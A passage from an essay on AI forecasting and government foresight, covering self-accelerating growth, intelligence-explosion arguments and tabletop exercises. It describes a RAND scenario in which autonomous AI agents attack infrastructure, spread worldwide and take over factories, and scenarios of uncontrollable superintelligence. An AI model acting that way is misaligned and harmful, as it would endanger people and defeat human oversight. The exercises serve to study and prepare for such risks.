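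AI forecasts already reach people who control budgets. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told an EU budget conference the same year that, when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026. If such statements lead governments to fund more data centres, the statements may help bring about the predicted progress.

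Forecasts that influence policy are also hard to judge afterwards. If a warning of AGI by 2030 leads governments to restrict AI development and AGI arrives in 2040, the warning will look wrong even if AGI would have arrived by 2030 without the restrictions.

Conditional questions are a partial remedy. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because officials can learn little from a single probability about what their own actions would achieve. Forecasters could, for example, give one date for AGI if governments limit the largest training runs and another if they do not. Only one of those conditions will come true, so nobody will be able to check the other date. Most published timelines don't include even that comparison. AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that science continues without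 major disruption, so its median of 2047 doesn't account for some of the wars, crises and government interventions that long-term planners have to consider.

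## Theories and historical studies of abrupt change

Economic projections and dated forecasts work best when change is fairly gradual. Foresight writers use "discontinuity" for at least four kinds of abrupt change. Planners need to tell them apart because some come with years of warning and others with none.

### Four kinds of discontinuity

The mildest kind of abrupt change is a fast but steady trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. This trend is easy to extrapolate because it is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But if it continues, capacity will grow about 36-fold (3.3³) in the time it takes a regulator to write a rule over three years.

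A smooth trend can also cause abrupt change when it crosses a threshold. Suppose an AI system has to get 100 steps right in a row to finish a job. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes 37 per cent of jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent, it finishes 90 per cent. This small improvement per step turns a system that usually fails into one that usually works. Prices can have the same effect. A firm has little reason to replace a clerk with an AI system that costs twice the clerk's salary, but a strong reason once it costs half. Firms reach that point at different times, so the change is more gradual across the economy than within one firm.

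In a self-accelerating process, each advance speeds up the next. AI systems that help build better AI systems are the usual example. Such a process can look like ordinary growth for a long time.

The last kind is an unforeseen event. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI system it had trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent. The Government Office for Science says this release and China's later lead in open-weight models ended America's uncontested leadership in AI.

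A single AI transition could include all four. Steady growth in computing power might make AI systems reliable enough to do research, this might then speed up AI progress, and a government might react in a way nobody expected.

### Weak signals, wild cards and shocks

A planner can extend a steady trend, and can look for thresholds by asking at what price or error rate people would change their behavior. Unforeseen events are harder to prepare for, so foresight units have developed tools for them.

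The management theorist Igor Ansoff brought the idea of weak signals into business strategy in 1975. He argued that firms which wait for precise information about a threat often get it too late to respond. He proposed that firms match their response to how much they know. Managers with only a vague sense that something is changing would watch it more closely and keep their commitments flexible, then make specific preparations as the threat becomes clearer.

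AI research offers an example of a weak signal. In its 2026 report, the Government Office for Science counts at least one concrete case in which AI had enabled a moderate breakthrough in AI research. One case proves very little, but a ministry that noticed it could still assign somebody to follow the subject and avoid signing a twenty-year contract that assumed slow progress. Weak signals are much easier to recognise afterwards, however. Most small, surprising developments lead nowhere, and a team with a favourite theory can always find a few that fit it.

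A wild card is an unlikely event with a large effect, which planners use to test where an existing plan would fail. For example, they might suppose that a blockade of Taiwan stops exports of advanced chips for two years. They don't need to get the cause right, because a plan that survives the blockade will probably also survive an earthquake that damages the same factories. But planners can only test the wild cards they think of.

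The Government Office for Science sorts shocks into three kinds and gives an AI example of each:

- Policies that people expect to work might fail. The government and leading AI companies could agree on safety checks, and the checks might not work because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every possible use.
- Trends that people expect to continue might stop. The big technology companies have stayed at or near the frontier because they quickly catch up with any rival that gets ahead, and one day they might not.
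- Events that nobody expects might happen. Few people expect every country to support the same AI safety standards, but it is possible.

For each shock, officials ask whether it would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their sector, and what preparations would help. The third example is a welcome surprise, which is useful because departments can also be unprepared for good news.

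One of the more likely AI discontinuities, a smooth trend crossing a threshold, doesn't fit these categories very well because no policy has failed and no trend has stopped. I would add a fourth question to the list: what if this trend continues for as long as the projections assume?

### Why scenario writers leave surprises out

Many scenario studies contain no discontinuity. In 2005, van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt compared 22 scenario studies and found that 11 included a discontinuity, according to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009). Seven of those 11 explored the future in general, and four were meant to support decisions. In all but one of the 11, the writers worked by intuition and discussion, without a formal procedure. None of the studies based on computer models included a discontinuity.

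The result for models fits de Jouvenel's criticism of econometric forecasting. A model does not produce a break in its own equations unless somebody deliberately adds one.

The European Environment Agency reviewed research that suggests further reasons. Postma and Liebl argued that the usual method of crossing two axes tends to exclude paradoxical developments because they look inconsistent. The British team's test of paired outcomes carries the same risk, as the case of low AI adoption with high job losses showed. Hodgkinson and Wright found that managers may reject a scenario if it contains a threat they can't deal with. In 1999, a US commission examined 20 studies of national security and found that they mostly extrapolated current concerns.

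Scenario writers can avoid some of this by starting from individual events and trends and working out what they might lead to, which makes it easier to keep combinations that seem odd at first. But not every study needs a discontinuity. A town planning its water supply for the next five years may reasonably leave one out. The comparison covers only 22 studies, all more than twenty years old, and does not show that studies with discontinuities led to better decisions.

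### How often technology jumps

Planners could more easily decide whether to include a break if they knew how often breaks happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is a large attempt to answer that question for technology. The researchers collected suggested examples of sudden progress, chose 21 areas, and found data on 38 trends in them, such as the height of the tallest building.

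AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units and had been improving by 2 units a year, and five years later a new invention took it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if, in its subjective judgement, the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

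Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had a large one. The researchers counted 88 jumps from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) uses that figure to summarize the project.

Nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. But the researchers found no jump of ten years or more in the energy of particle accelerators, the capacity of telecommunications, or American deaths from syphilis after the introduction of penicillin.

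These figures can't give the frequency of jumps in technology generally, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. About 32 per cent of their trends had a large and robust jump, a figure they describe as something like an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* attempts a rough correction. It starts from 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big jump, and assumes that a third of those 12 would count as large and robust after closer study. This gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, which may still be too high.

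AI Impacts also found an average of 0.001 large and robust jumps per trend per year. At that rate, a single trend would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of such a jump over a 25-year planning horizon. But a government relies on many trends, and across 40 independent ones it should expect one such jump in 25 years. The true number is probably lower, since the rate comes from trends selected for their jumps.

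The size of a jump depends on which trend the researcher expects to continue. The *Great Eastern*, a huge British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in the Royal Navy's largest ships if their size had been growing exponentially. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead if their size had been growing hyperbolically, with the growth rate itself rising. The choice of curve also determines whether the two Royal Navy trends contain 17 jumps or none.

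Measuring jumps in years of progress also misses large ones in fields that already move quickly. If AI task horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or a more than 100,000-fold increase. A system that raised the task horizon from one hour to 1,000 hours overnight would be less than six years ahead of the trend. The catalogue would not count it because it falls short of ten years, even though most labour ministries would consider it abrupt.

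A technology can also become very important without a jump. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that led many researchers to take up the kind of neural networks used today, was not ten years ahead of the trend, although that trend was based on only two years of competition results. The best chess programs overtook the best human players between 1984 and 2018 on a smooth trend, with no ten-year jump in their ratings.

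In an older assessment, AI Impacts put the default chance of a large jump around the arrival of AGI quite low. It was not convinced by arguments that AGI is a special case, but did not rule them out. The best known of these is that AI will accelerate its own development.

### The mathematics of self-acceleration

A simple equation describes growth that feeds on itself:

dA/dt = a·A^(1+b)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises per year, a is a constant that sets the pace, and b determines how the level of technology feeds back into its growth rate. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of a·A^b. If b is negative, the growth rate falls as technology advances. If b is zero, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If b is positive, each advance raises the growth rate.

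For a positive b, the solution is:

A(t) = A₀(1 − b·g·t)^(−1/b)

A₀ is the starting level and g is the initial growth rate. The bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at t = 1/(b·g), when A becomes infinite.

With b = 0.5, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by 41 per cent, so each doubling takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before. If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, the first three doublings take about 29, 21 and 15 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. If growth starts at 20 per cent, they fit into 10 years. The OECD's "Progress Accelerates" trajectory, in which each doubling of the task horizon takes 10 per cent less time, follows the same equation with b at about 0.15.

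The table compares the two kinds of growth, both starting from 1. The first two columns give the year for each starting rate.

| Year, starting at 2% | Year, starting at 20% | Exponential growth | Self-accelerating growth (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| 30 | 3 | 1.82 | 2.04 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 70 | 7 | 4.06 | 11.1 |
| 80 | 8 | 4.95 | 25 |
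| 90 | 9 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 7.24 | 10,000 |

On the slower path, the two curves differ by only 5 per cent after 20 years and would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. The self-accelerating economy grows at 4 per cent a year by year 50, which would seem healthy rather than alarming, then at 10 per cent in year 80 and 20 per cent in year 90. A ministry that waited for 10 per cent growth before taking the possibility seriously would have used up four fifths of the time available to prepare.

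The date is also very sensitive to b. If b is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the 100 years become 200, and early data rarely give a precise enough estimate of b to tell which value is right.

A curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to about two thousand years of world population figures, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed, mainly because people had fewer children, not because of a physical limit. The feedback in the equation, in which a larger population grows at a faster rate, no longer held.

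Physical limits would eventually stop any such process. For AI, these include the electricity supply, how fast heat can be removed from chips, the output of chip factories and the time needed to build more factories. Experiments take time, and signals between chips can't travel faster than light. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

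The fact that nothing real becomes infinite is only mildly reassuring. If limits stopped the slower path in the table at 100 times its starting level, this would happen in year 90, after technology had multiplied 25-fold in 40 years. Planners need to know how far the process can go before it reaches a limit.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that this would certainly lead to an intelligence explosion. He treated machine design as intellectual work, so a machine that does this work better than people should be able to design a successor that does it even better.

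William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse developed a broader version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which AI speeds up research in general. The number of human researchers grows slowly, because each one takes decades to raise and train. AI research labour can grow much faster, because companies can add chips, run more copies of a model on each chip and make each copy more capable. Once AI systems can do most of what researchers do, total research effort grows roughly as fast as AI labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Their argument does not depend on growth becoming infinite, or even accelerating for long.

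The main question is how much progress the extra effort brings. Cunningham and colleagues point out that fully automated AI research would not necessarily lead to an explosion, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, do not grow. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where capabilities become infinite in finite time.

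Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of AI capability. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps the systems do research. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects add up to more than 1:

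direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The sum of the effects corresponds to 1 + b in the growth equation. In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.3 and the loop through AI capability adds 0.5. The total is 0.8, so b is −0.2 and progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips. If better AI raises the loop's contribution to 0.9, b becomes 0.2 and progress accelerates even if they add no more.

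Economists have found that the direct effect is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Companies have had to keep increasing research effort just to maintain steady growth. An intelligence explosion therefore requires a product that does much of the research, which those industries lacked.

### Where the loop could break

The main objection to the argument is that AI research needs more than intelligence. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million brilliant AI researchers with no additional chips might spend most of their time waiting. Data could also run short, or human judgement might become the constraint. The Government Office for Science warns that decision-making could limit the speed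 of a highly automated laboratory if AI systems can't master tasks whose results are hard to check.

A bottleneck can limit explosive growth to a short spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each needing 50 hours of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process to almost nothing, the total falls only from 100 hours to about 50. Efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until someone speeds up the other process. Observers could not predict this stop from the growth rate during the spurt.

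Algorithms and computing power may also depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and others that many algorithmic improvements bring larger gains when developers train bigger models. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until companies had enough chips to use them, so ideas would accumulate while capabilities stagnated. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies wanted them, and they might find other kinds if chips became scarce.

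The bottlenecks could ease as AI becomes more useful. More capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build even more capable ones. This economic loop is slower because companies have to build data centres and power supplies. It also depends on public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

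Even a real acceleration might stay narrow. AI systems learn most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics, so they could become extremely good at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at running a clinic or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system could discover a method that makes AI better at everything.

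The economist William Nordhaus looked for a broad economic acceleration in a paper he first circulated in 2015. In his model, acceleration depends mainly on how easily information and computing can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If they can do so easily, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise. He tested American data for these signs and concluded that an economic singularity was not near. His tests are useful to a finance ministry, but they would detect a narrow acceleration late, because AI research could speed up for years before the effect appeared in national accounts.

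### Is AI speeding up AI research?

By 2026 there was good evidence that AI was helping AI researchers, and weaker evidence on how much. Cunningham and colleagues collected several measurements. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain. People are poor judges of their own productivity, though, and an influential METR study in 2025 found that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. In April 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

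Task horizons have also been doubling faster. The Government Office for Science cites METR figures of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. That 180-fold increase is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months, compared with one every seven months in the older trend. Two measurements give only a rough growth rate, but the change is large.

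Self-acceleration would shorten doubling times, but shorter doubling times do not prove it. Much of the progress may have come from companies greatly increasing their spending on chips and staff over the same period. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if that spending stopped growing, but nobody has tested this.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to estimate the strength of the loop directly. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. Their estimate has three parts:

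1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. A 1 per cent increase in effort has therefore brought about a 1 per cent increase in efficiency.
2. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must then raise research effort by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5).

Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) = 1.09). For each point to add 15 per cent, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and staff time is only one of the inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues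 conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The average could hide much of that strengthening. If each of the first 8 points brought a 5 per cent gain and each of the last 8 brought a 13 per cent gain, the total gain would still be about fourfold, but the loop would now be close to the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The next table applies the same formula to some of these estimates, again assuming that research effort triples each year.

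| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the 9 per cent figure would already exceed the threshold. Other evidence suggests the threshold may be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is bringing less progress than the calculation assumes. "Not yet self-sustaining" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but revising one input could overturn it.

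Forecasters also thought a strong acceleration was possible but unlikely. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. Both groups answered before most of the 2026 evidence existed.

AI companies have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much of their research budgets the companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, and no trial that measures how much more research people get done when they switch to a slightly better model. Until companies publish these figures, a government can't estimate b well enough to tell a steady trend from the early years of an accelerating one.

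## Tabletop exercises, experiments and use in government

A government may have to respond to AI before it can tell whether progress is accelerating, and tabletop exercises let people practise this. A facilitator presents an invented crisis to a small group, whose members usually play ministers, officials or company leaders, and asks them to decide what to do. Unlike readers of a scenario study, players have to recommend something before the session ends.

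### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's "Day After" format is older than its work on AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers used it to study nuclear proliferation before adapting it to attacks on information systems. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations on advanced AI. RAND's researchers think AGI's effects are too large and uncertain for the US government to handle mainly through policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, and use the exercises to find out what officials would need during a crisis.

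*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one RAND exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run takes two hours and requires no preparation. The players act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, who advise the president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they recommend a response. In a second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and they advise again. RAND sets the story 12 to 18 months ahead and otherwise leaves the world as it is, so players can't assume anybody has fixed today's weaknesses.

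The four runs had 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, nearly half of them junior. The mix varied a lot between runs. The third had one official and eleven analysts, while all eleven players in the fourth had government experience.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate.

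In every run, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so acting on a wrong guess would rule out the right response. Players therefore also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

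The players then found that they lacked much of what they wanted to use. They did not know which vulnerable systems to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down selected robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them. Many of those machines belong to private companies or come from abroad. In the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

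Smith and colleagues used these gaps to draw up a list of capabilities and plans for the government to consider, including faster analysis of AI systems, backups for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI.

### Other crises, similar gaps

RAND's other scenarios test different parts of government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

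Players disagreed about what to do largely because they disagreed about what AGI would give its owner. Those who expected the first to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Nobody had a quick way to check the company's claim. How much time players thought they had also depended on how they defined AGI, which forecasters disagree about too.

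In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 people took part in ten exercises about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. They split over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

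RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran tabletop exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded.

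The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem. Most governments have little influence over the leading AI developers, so their position is closer to the second turn than the first.

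### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

A RAND exercise covers about a week of crisis, whereas Intelligence Rising covers years and its crises result from the players' own choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep some choices secret. All teams commit to their choices before they see what the others have done, and the facilitator works out the results, often with dice. Research moves the teams along a "technology tree" towards what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society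 as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, it usually rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe, with better odds if someone has done the necessary safety research.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, though conference games had up to 60. The groups that played included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism community, many of whose members already worry about AI risk.

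The same patterns kept returning:

- When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing.
- Governments usually reacted to the last problem. Some players were still working on misinformation when companies were automating large numbers of jobs.
- Spying was common, and stolen research could overturn a lead late in the game.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI.
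- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and in those that did, somebody often cheated.

In a typical game, global stability began at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In about a third of the most recent games, competition over chips led China to take over Taiwan's chip factories by force. That slowed Western AI companies but did not stop AI progress.

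No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew the safety arguments well. The format probably contributed. Teams often reached this level of AI on the final turn, so a team that waited might never get another chance to win, whereas a real company could still deploy after waiting six months. Some games went better because players paused earlier, before anyone reached AGI.

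Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues conclude that governments should build trust early and make agreements with strict verification, since talks under time pressure at the end of a game usually failed. They also came to believe an agreement must guarantee each state's autonomy after the technology arrives, because otherwise the losing side may see its rival's deployment as a threat to its existence and attack. Even the best-run games typically ended with a roll of the dice, because the designers assumed nobody could be certain an advanced system was safe.

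### One day in Ottawa

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day exercise with the government's Privy Council Office on 26 March 2025. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030, without teams or dice. The organisers had sent them a background paper, and staff from Policy Horizons, Canada's foresight unit, led two of the discussion groups.

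Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the five scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* from 30 possibilities, which combine five paths for AI capabilities, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition (many leading developers, two, or one). They preferred extreme futures, arguing that governments tend to neglect them.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main security worry |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as in 2025, but easier to control | Misuse |
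| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI | People gradually lose control of decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between AI powers |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | At least one uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction |

The organisers concluded that governments should start preparing for the whole range, including AGI or superintelligence within five years, and argued that even a 5 per cent chance would be too large to ignore. Participants recommended stronger cyber defences, checks that stop one person or faction from controlling powerful AI, and arms control between the leading AI powers, among other measures. A much stronger recommendation was to prevent any developer in the world from building AGI until a legitimate authority judged the risk tolerable. The report doesn't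 necessarily reflect every participant's views.

Much of the conclusion followed from the choice of scenarios. Three of the five contain superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out a future with AGI but no superintelligence because they expect AGI to lead to superintelligence almost at once, which is one side of the dispute about an intelligence explosion. A participant who thought that the need for experiments or a shortage of chips would keep AI near human level for a decade had no scenario in which to explore that future, although it might be the most useful one for a labour ministry.

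### What a game can show

The three kinds of exercise leave different amounts to the players.

| | Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising | Ottawa workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times held | 4 | 43 | 1 |
| What participants did | Advised the president twice | Ran a government or company for several turns | Discussed five futures |
| What determined the next event | A script | Players' choices, a facilitator and dice | Nothing, because each future was fixed |

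Games are good at revealing practical gaps. A minister may assume that somebody keeps a list of systems to disconnect in an emergency until she has to ask for it in a game. A few runs can be enough to find such gaps, because a department can check afterwards whether the list exists. The check is necessary because most players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, who may not know about every government plan. Games can also expose confusion over authority. In Two Moonshots and the European exercises, governments had no settled way of dealing with the companies that owned the technology and knew most about it.

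A finding is less informative when the designers have built it into the rules. Attribution dominated the first turn of Robot Insurgency because the script withheld the attacker's identity. The finding that the possible responses excluded each other was less predictable. Intelligence Rising was designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which made governments likely to fall behind. But the government teams could have acted early, and they mostly did not.

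The findings also depend on the judgement of three facilitators, who helped to design Intelligence Rising, decided what happened in the games and drew the lessons. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge that all this introduces bias. They also note that players, who came mainly from the United States and Europe, were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Players usually portrayed China as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about safety. This is evidence of how such players imagine China, and a foreign ministry should be wary of using it to predict Beijing's behaviour.

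All 43 Intelligence Rising games shared a set of rules and a small group of referees, so counting their outcomes, like counting scenarios, doesn't give real-world probabilities. More games under the same rules would only give a more precise estimate of what happens in the game.

Organisers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly identify the attacker. If the new groups reached better decisions than the earlier ones, that would support spending money on attribution. The groups would have to be similar, though. With a dozen players in each run, one persuasive general could easily affect the decisions more than the new capability does.

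### Do scenarios change people's judgement?

The Intelligence Rising facilitators saw players change their beliefs considerably, and many players came to accept that AI could transform society quickly. But the facilitators relied on their own observations, and a lecture might have had the same effect. Controlled studies from business and transport better show the effect of scenarios themselves.

In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues had experienced practitioners judge investments in transport infrastructure before and after working with scenarios. Using several scenarios did not make the practitioners generally more or less confident. Their view of an investment tended to improve after a scenario in which it was useful and to worsen after one in which it was not. They also became more inclined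 towards flexible options.

This supports one of the main claims for scenario planning, that it encourages people to keep their options open. It also shows how much organisers can influence participants' views by choosing the scenario. Suppose a ministry is considering a new power line for data centres. A workshop on Take-Off would probably make the line look better and one on Slow Burn would make it look worse, though neither would provide evidence of how likely those futures are. An average across the two groups might show no change, even if every official had changed her mind.

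In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested how scenario planning affected management students' decisions. It improved the quality of the decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same option is described as a gain or as a loss. However, a student solving a business case is in a very different situation from a minister who must defend a budget, and the researchers could judge the decisions without waiting decades for the results.

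Both studies examined settings very different from AI policy. Transport planners know roughly what a road does, whereas officials planning for AI disagree about what the technology will be. An official who changes her mind at a workshop also has to persuade a finance ministry that did not attend. The experiments make it reasonable to expect AI scenarios to influence the people who use them, but they don't show that governments then make better long-term decisions.

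### From the workshop to the department

The British government has made some effort to use AI scenarios in policymaking. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government used its first set to stress-test policies, and it wants the 2026 set to become a shared baseline. It asks policy teams to write more specific versions for their own sectors and offers to help. Wide use is encouraging, but a department can run a workshop without changing its plans. A list of policies that changed as a result of the scenarios would be better evidence of their influence.

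The health department made a more concrete adaptation, extending three of the five scenarios beyond 2030 and treating high AI capability as given. This let officials concentrate on how AI might affect health care, including matters the department has some influence over, such as adoption in hospitals. The approach is also a sensible way to keep the number of futures manageable over a longer horizon.

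The drawback is that the exercise no longer tests what happens if AI falls short of expectations. That could matter a great deal for health spending, which the OBR expects to rise partly because productivity in health care lags behind the rest of the economy. A department that counted on AI to close this gap would need to test its plans against at least one scenario in which the gap remains.

Such work needs more than good scenarios to last. The School of International Futures, a non-profit that works with governments on foresight, wrote the 2021 review for the UK government that used Canada as a case. The review treated foresight as a system made up of an organisation's culture, processes, structures and people. A skilled unit can produce excellent reports and have little influence if budget officials never have to read them. Sarma and colleagues take a similar view of AI forecasts, which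 they think decision-makers have underused. They expect that senior officials will have to coordinate the use of forecasts in planning, because ad hoc arrangements rarely achieve this.

Senior officials can also end foresight work. In August 2025, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced it was closing the Strategic Futures Group, the team behind *Global Trends*. The office accused the group of violating professional standards in a draft of the next report to promote a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Critics objected that the government was giving up one of its few teams with time to think beyond the current crisis.

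Whether or not the accusation was fair, the closure shows that foresight units are politically vulnerable. Their job includes describing futures that contradict government policy, which a leader can easily mistake for opposing it. Analysts elsewhere may leave out unwelcome futures as a result, which would make their reports safer to publish but less useful. A unit that reports to several departments or to parliament would be harder to close, though it might also be further from the people making decisions.

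### Waiting for the event that changes everything

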